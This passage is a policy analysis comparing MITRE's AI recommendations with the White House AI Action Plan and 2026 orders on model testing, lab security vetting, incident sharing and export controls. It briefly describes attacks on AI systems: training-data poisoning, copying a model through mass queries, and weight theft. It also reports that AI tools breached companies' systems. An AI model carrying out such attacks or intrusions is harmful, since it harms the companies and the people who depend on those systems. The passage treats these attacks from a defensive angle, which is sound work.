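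Red teaming is therefore the most significant omission. A buyer as large as the federal government can insist on independent tests without regulating the whole market, and other customers benefit if it publishes the results. Extra tests do delay purchases, which conflicts with MITRE's call for faster procurement, and they burden small suppliers more. But without a testing requirement, the filing offered no way to make a reluctant vendor submit to testing. MITRE noted in the memo that red teaming makes a system "safer" only in the areas that testers investigate.

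### The Plan's evaluation measures

The White House went further than the filing by recommending in the Plan that NIST publish guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI for their own missions, and that federal science agencies support research on measuring AI systems. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would invest in testbeds, where researchers could test AI in secure, real-world settings in fields such as farming, transport and healthcare. These testbeds are the closest match to the test environments MITRE wanted.

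The White House also wanted an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies, under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. AGORA's copy places this recommendation in a passage about malicious inputs, such as corrupted training data. That emphasis is narrower than MITRE's, and the agencies also need to know whether a system works well when it isn't under attack.

The largest addition concerns frontier models. The White House chose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to lead their evaluation. CAISI would work with developers to test whether their models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models.

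These evaluations have a different purpose from assurance as MITRE described it. CAISI would examine what a powerful model could enable anyone to do, while a hospital needs to know whether a particular product works on its own patients. A model that is no help in building a bomb could still be unsuitable for a hospital because it misses 15% of collapsed lungs.

Parts of the Plan are closer to MITRE's 2024 memos than to its filing. The White House proposed that DARPA, the military research agency, lead a research program on understanding and controlling AI systems and making them harder to attack. This work overlaps with alignment research. The White House also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security flaws and other problems. It said only that regulators should "explore" using evaluations to apply existing law, and it did not propose requiring independent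 red teaming before agencies buy AI.

By late 2026 the government had made visible progress on some of these recommendations. In July, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), it uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. This can make the scores more reliable, since developers cannot train a model on test questions they have never seen. It is unclear how far agencies have got with the evaluation guidelines, the testbeds and the intelligence standard.

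CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Earlier agreements gave NIST access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

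### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) 60 days to develop two things in consultation with NIST and others.

A classified process measures how good AI models are at hacking, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a separate voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Developers and the government can choose those partners together, to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defenses before attackers have similar tools.

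The order states that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Miami Herald reported that the administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. An earlier draft had a 90-day window instead of a 30-day one, according to Tom's Hardware.

In some ways the order is narrower than the Plan. Its benchmark covers hacking but not biological or chemical weapons. It has the NSA decide which models qualify and does not mention CAISI, although Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. Three days after the order, Trump issued a separate national security memorandum. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust and controllable.

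Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration met its August 1 deadline for the framework but would not disclose the contents. A White House official announced the completed tests days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The official did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report results. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal publication Lawfare.

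Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because they could reveal what the NSA knows about attacking computer systems. That reason hardly applies to basic rules such as who may take part and how to appeal a decision. Secrecy also limits how much the framework can help adoption, because a bank that the government hasn't chosen as a trusted partner never sees the results and so cannot base its confidence in a model on them.

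The Congressional Research Service warned that voluntary testing could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models or if the review is too short. Congress could require tests instead, and a 2025 House bill, H.R. 6356, would do so for certain models. Conner, by contrast, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, despite the order's explicit language. Companies may feel pressure to cooperate because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. A published rule would be better than informal pressure, which can vary widely from company to company.

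Mingyan Liu argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. She proposed that FFRDCs act as independent assessors, and named MITRE's National Security Engineering Center as a candidate. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

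Liu argued that these centers do not depend on money from AI developers and so have no stake in the result. That makes them more independent of the companies but not of the government, since the centers she named work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and may hesitate to tell an important customer that it is wrong. Publishing an unclassified summary of each disagreement would make such hesitation easier to detect.

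## Protecting AI companies, models and data centers

The filing covers security under eleven short headings, more than any other subject. MITRE warned that countries such as China and Russia are trying to "steal, poison/disrupt, or destroy" American data, AI secrets and infrastructure. A defense against one of these threats may not protect against another. For example, encrypting a model's files makes them harder to steal but does not keep a data center running when someone cuts the power.

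| Threat | Example | MITRE's main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of models and secrets | An employee copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) | Staff vetting, network monitoring, counterintelligence, export controls |
| Tampering with data or models | An attacker plants false examples in training data | ATLAS combined with standard security controls, supplier vetting |
| Attacks on data centers | Saboteurs cut off electricity or cooling water | Controlled access, regular audits, resilient operations |
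| Attacks that use AI | Criminals use AI to break into a power company | Incident response plans, clearer rules on misuse, monitoring of adversaries' methods |

Most of these remedies are standard advice, with no dates or responsible agency. The exception is the vetting of staff and suppliers, for which MITRE wanted federal guidelines finished in 2025 and full implementation across "government AI innovation partners" by 2026.

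### Commercial security clearances

MITRE proposed a process similar to security clearances for people whose work is sensitive but not classified, including staff in "critical industrial programs" and in the Federal Frontier Labs. The checks would cover suitability (roughly, whether someone is honest and reliable) and counterintelligence (whether a foreign government might be directing or pressuring them).

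MITRE called this an extension of National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which Trump signed in January 2021 to protect federally funded research from foreign interference. The memorandum applies to recipients of federal research money and relies mainly on disclosure. Researchers who apply for federal money must disclose foreign jobs, funding and links to foreign talent programs. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also run research security programs, which cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, training and export controls. "Extension" understates the change, because MITRE would add background vetting and apply it to private companies.

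A private AI lab with no government contract or grant might employ an engineer, a US citizen, who can copy the weights of its best unreleased model. She needs no clearance because she never handles classified information, and the 2021 memorandum does not cover her because the lab receives no federal research money. Export law restricts the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals, even inside the United States, but she is a citizen. The lab can check her criminal record and previous jobs, but it cannot search intelligence files that might show regular meetings with a foreign spy.

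MITRE's program could fill this gap, but the wording doesn't make clear which companies it would cover. MITRE said vetting should extend beyond federal employees and contractors, but the 2026 date applies only to the government's "partners". A lab that has no dealings with the government might not count as one. MITRE also did not say whether a company could refuse to take part, who would pay, or what would happen to an employee who failed the vetting.

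The labs take the threat of state espionage seriously. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA. Former intelligence officers know what to look for, but they generally lose access to the government's files when they leave. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the federal government should treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. This makes economic sense because the whole country bears some of the harm if a rival state steals a model, so a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing theft.

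Vetting doesn't stop a hacker who uses an engineer's stolen password. A lab could reduce both this risk and the risk from insiders by letting fewer people copy the model weights and requiring two of them to approve each transfer.

The biggest drawback is probably the harm to hiring. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a survey in which 38% of authors at leading AI conferences had done their undergraduate degrees in China. Ordinary clearances require US citizenship, with rare exceptions, so a close copy of that system would exclude many of the people who build American models. Some might take their skills to China, which is recruiting them. MITRE did not address whether non-citizens could qualify.

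Thorough vetting also intrudes on privacy, because it can cover a person's finances, travel and foreign contacts. In California, where most leading labs have their headquarters, an employer that commissions an outside investigation must describe it to the candidate, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, since a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive details and give the lab only a recommendation. That would help the lab, but an engineer could lose her job over an error she never gets to see, so she would need a right of appeal to someone who can read the file.

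Just Security's answer to most of these problems is to match the vetting to the access:

- Most employees would need only checks of their immigration status and of government watchlists.
- People who use unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, would have their foreign contacts reviewed.
- The few who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous checks, possibly including continuous vetting.

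This is a better design than MITRE's, which would "thoroughly" vet people involved in AI development and deployment without distinguishing among them. Under this design, the engineer would get the strictest checks and a colleague who designs the chat window the lightest. People would also be judged more by their contacts and conduct than by their nationality. According to Just Security, administration officials had reportedly considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models until the industry objected.

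The Plan contains no commercial clearance program. Its closest recommendation, a single sentence in AGORA's copy, is that defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies work with CAISI to help leading developers protect themselves against hackers, insider threats and other risks. The June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity did not create a vetting program either.

The government came closest three days after that order. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting personnel. The engineer's employer could therefore get help, but only if it volunteers and the agencies choose to offer it. It is unclear whether the officials met the deadline.

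The government did not meet MITRE's 2025 date for guidelines. Just Security was still asking it to publish a vetting framework after the June memorandum, and as of early December there is no sign of the full implementation that MITRE wanted by 2026. The White House never adopted either date. The 2025 date was unrealistic because it left less than ten months to design a new kind of vetting, settle its legal basis and consult the companies.

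### Vetting suppliers

Malicious code can reach an AI lab through a software update even if the lab's engineers have been vetted. MITRE therefore recommended "trusted suppliers" of chips, software and communications equipment, along with federal vetting of the supply chains behind frontier AI programs. The vetting would be modeled on the Defense Department's facility clearance, which a company needs before it can do classified work. Officials review who owns and runs the company and whether a foreign government could influence it. MITRE wanted a version for commercial suppliers, with standards that industry would help write.

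These checks can identify a supplier that a hostile state controls, but not an honest supplier that someone has hacked. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in an American company's software updates. The company would probably have passed an ownership check. Labs would still need to test what they buy and monitor it afterwards.

In the Plan, the White House instead sought to use American products in the country's AI computing systems and keep foreign adversaries' technology out of the energy and telecommunications networks that support them. A rule based on country of origin is easier to enforce than a requirement to investigate every supplier, but it does not address careless American suppliers. Supplier vetting had the same 2025 and 2026 dates as staff vetting, and the government does not appear to have met them for either.

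### ATLAS and standard security controls

MITRE recommended dealing with tampering by combining the NIST 800-53 catalog of controls with its own ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a public knowledge base of ways to attack AI. MITRE bases ATLAS on real attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams.

ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at each stage, and by technique, which is the method used to reach it. For example, one tactic is getting secrets out of a system, and one technique for this is to send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers.

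A hypothetical example shows how combining ATLAS with 800-53 could help, though the filing doesn't give one. A bank trains a fraud detector on past transactions, and a criminal wants the detector to ignore a certain kind of transfer. The bank's security team learns from ATLAS that attackers can corrupt training data. The team then looks in 800-53 for controls that would prevent this, such as limits on who can edit the records, logs of every change and checks that stored files have not changed.

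Those controls should catch an employee who alters the bank's own records. They would miss false records in data the bank bought, because the files were already corrupt when they arrived. The team needs a further test, such as running the detector on transfers the bank knows to be fraudulent. Starting from the attack makes this gap easier to see than working through a general checklist.

The combination is sensible, though ATLAS is most useful against attacks that someone has already seen or demonstrated. MITRE was recommending its own work, but ATLAS is free, so MITRE stood to gain influence more than sales. The White House called for baseline AI security practices within 120 days in the June 2026 memorandum, but only for the national security agencies, not businesses like the bank.

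### Sharing incidents among competitors

MITRE wanted AI companies to tell each other about attacks even though they compete. Suppose one lab finds thousands of fake accounts querying its model to copy it. A warning would let other labs block the same accounts. But the lab that warns them may embarrass itself in front of customers and attract questions from regulators, while its rivals get most of the benefit. Each company would therefore like the others to report more than it does itself.

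Other industries have information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which collect reports from their members and pass on warnings. MITRE's filing does not mention one for AI. Both of its July 2024 memos do, but they are inconsistent about whether it already existed. One asked the next administration to support the "recently established" AI-ISAC, while the other recommended creating an AI-ISAC within a year.

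The first memo proposed anonymous reports, linked to a national incident database such as ATLAS. Anonymity would work better for the thousands of companies that use AI than for the handful that build frontier models, since rivals could often guess which lab a report came from. MITRE also wanted the center to study failures that involve no attacker, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate.

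In the Plan, the White House recommended an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information on AI security threats across critical infrastructure. This proposal is closer to MITRE's memos than to its filing, but it is narrower because it does not clearly cover accidental failures. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC not tied to a particular sector. That suits AI, since a bank and a hospital may use the same model, but it also increases the risk of duplicating the work of the banking and health ISACs.

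Progress has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, said the AI-ISAC was still the subject of a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date (*AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Nextgov, 2026). The department does not appear to have opened the center since. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency had been absent from public discussions of the president's new AI task force.

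The government has since set up a different group. The June executive order, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The White House announced it in July as a way for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about software flaws and avoid duplicating work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The clearinghouse covers flaws that AI finds in software, such as a bug in a hospital's records system. MITRE was more concerned with attacks on AI itself, so the clearinghouse does not replace an AI-ISAC.

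Legal risk may be a bigger obstacle than organization. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. The think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the administration's approach relies heavily on the voluntary cooperation that this law makes possible. It pointed to a cyberattack that Anthropic found through its own monitoring, which the government might not have learned about otherwise. In November, the AI task force was discussing how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks as the law neared expiry, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

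Homeland Security has also replaced an older council in which companies discussed threats with the government. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the new one lacks the liability protections that had made executives willing to speak frankly. MITRE asked for legal protection for early adopters of AI but not for companies that report attacks, although the second group has a better claim to it. Legal protection that covered the report, but not any carelessness that may have caused the incident, would encourage openness without leaving victims to bear the losses.

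### Data centers

MITRE recommended stronger physical and digital security for data centers and for the communication lines, power and water they depend on. It proposed controlled access, regular audits and the ability to keep operating during a disruption. It did not say how strong an attack a site should be able to withstand, although defending against a foreign intelligence service costs far more than keeping out a burglar.

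The White House's Plan did set a security level, calling for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Defense and intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST would lead the work with industry and, where appropriate, federally funded research and development centers, which could include those MITRE runs.

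However, the Plan's standards are for data centers that serve the military and intelligence agencies. The engineer's lab probably trains its models in a commercial data center, which would not have to follow them. The standards therefore may not apply where companies keep their most valuable models. MITRE's proposal covers commercial data centers but sets no standard for them.

The June 2026 memorandum deals with both. It gave officials 90 days to write a roadmap for access to advanced computing, including high-security AI facilities for the national security agencies. The voluntary partnerships may also help secure the nation's data centers. It is unclear whether the roadmap or the Plan's technical standards are finished. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that proposes a more formal arrangement, with AI as a critical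 infrastructure sector and CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. Companies would gain access to federal services and tools.

### Two kinds of incident

MITRE proposed a national AI incident response strategy with two tracks. The first covers attacks on American AI, such as hacking a data center or stealing a model. Its priorities are to restore the system quickly and protect intellectual property. The second covers attacks that use AI, such as malicious software that shuts down part of the power grid. Its priorities are to contain the damage and maintain public confidence.

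The distinction is useful because different people respond first in each case. A lab's own engineers know how to restore a damaged model, while a power company and the government have to maintain the electricity supply. But "recovery" does not describe the response to theft very well, because the lab still has its model after a thief copies the weights, and nobody can make the thief return every copy. The urgent tasks are to find out what the thief can now do and to warn the people the stolen model could harm.

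The breaches that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 fit neither track, because American AI was the source and no foreign adversary was behind them. The Plan is broader here because it covers AI systems that fail for any reason.

The White House recommended adding AI to existing standards and to CISA's incident and vulnerability response playbooks rather than creating a separate national strategy. The playbooks set out the steps that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack. Security chiefs would have to consult AI and privacy officials and CAISI. As R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* explains, agencies would then revise their own playbooks to match. Updating playbooks is quicker than writing a new strategy and gives officials one set of instructions in an emergency, but private labs and power companies would still need their own. It is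 unclear whether CISA has revised its playbooks.

MITRE also wanted clearer legal lines between research and misuse. In the June order, Trump instead told the Attorney General to give priority to existing laws against hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud when criminals use AI to break into computers. The order also calls for wider access to defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. That access may do more for the second track than tougher prosecution, since American courts often can't reach foreign attackers.

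### Export controls

MITRE criticized "static lists" of restricted technology. It wanted export controls that use up-to-date intelligence to identify threats such as model theft and change as the threats do. Companies would still get "clear, predictable updates".

These aims conflict because a control that responds to last week's intelligence is hard to predict, and the government may be unable to explain it without revealing a source. Existing controls are also less static than MITRE implied. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or to release them to any foreign person, including one in the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and ended its foreign employees' access to them. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after two weeks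 of negotiation.

That episode shows that the government can already act quickly against a specific model, but its action lacked the predictability MITRE wanted. Published criteria for when a model needs a license, with an emergency exception that expires after a set period, would come closer to providing both speed and predictability.

The White House's Plan concentrated on chips. It recommended new controls on components of chipmaking equipment and pressure on allies to adopt similar rules, through tariffs if necessary. It also called for the Commerce Department to work with intelligence officials to find countries where smugglers divert chips, and to increase inspections there. This work with intelligence officials is the closest match to MITRE's threat-informed approach, although it uses intelligence to enforce the rules rather than rewrite them.

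The Plan also calls for officials to explore location verification, which would confirm that advanced chips are not in prohibited countries. One method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than about 1,500 kilometers away. MITRE had asked for security features in chip designs, but not for this one. Location verification could reveal a smuggled chip, but not a Chinese company that rents computing power from a data center in a permitted country. The government's progress on the idea is unclear.
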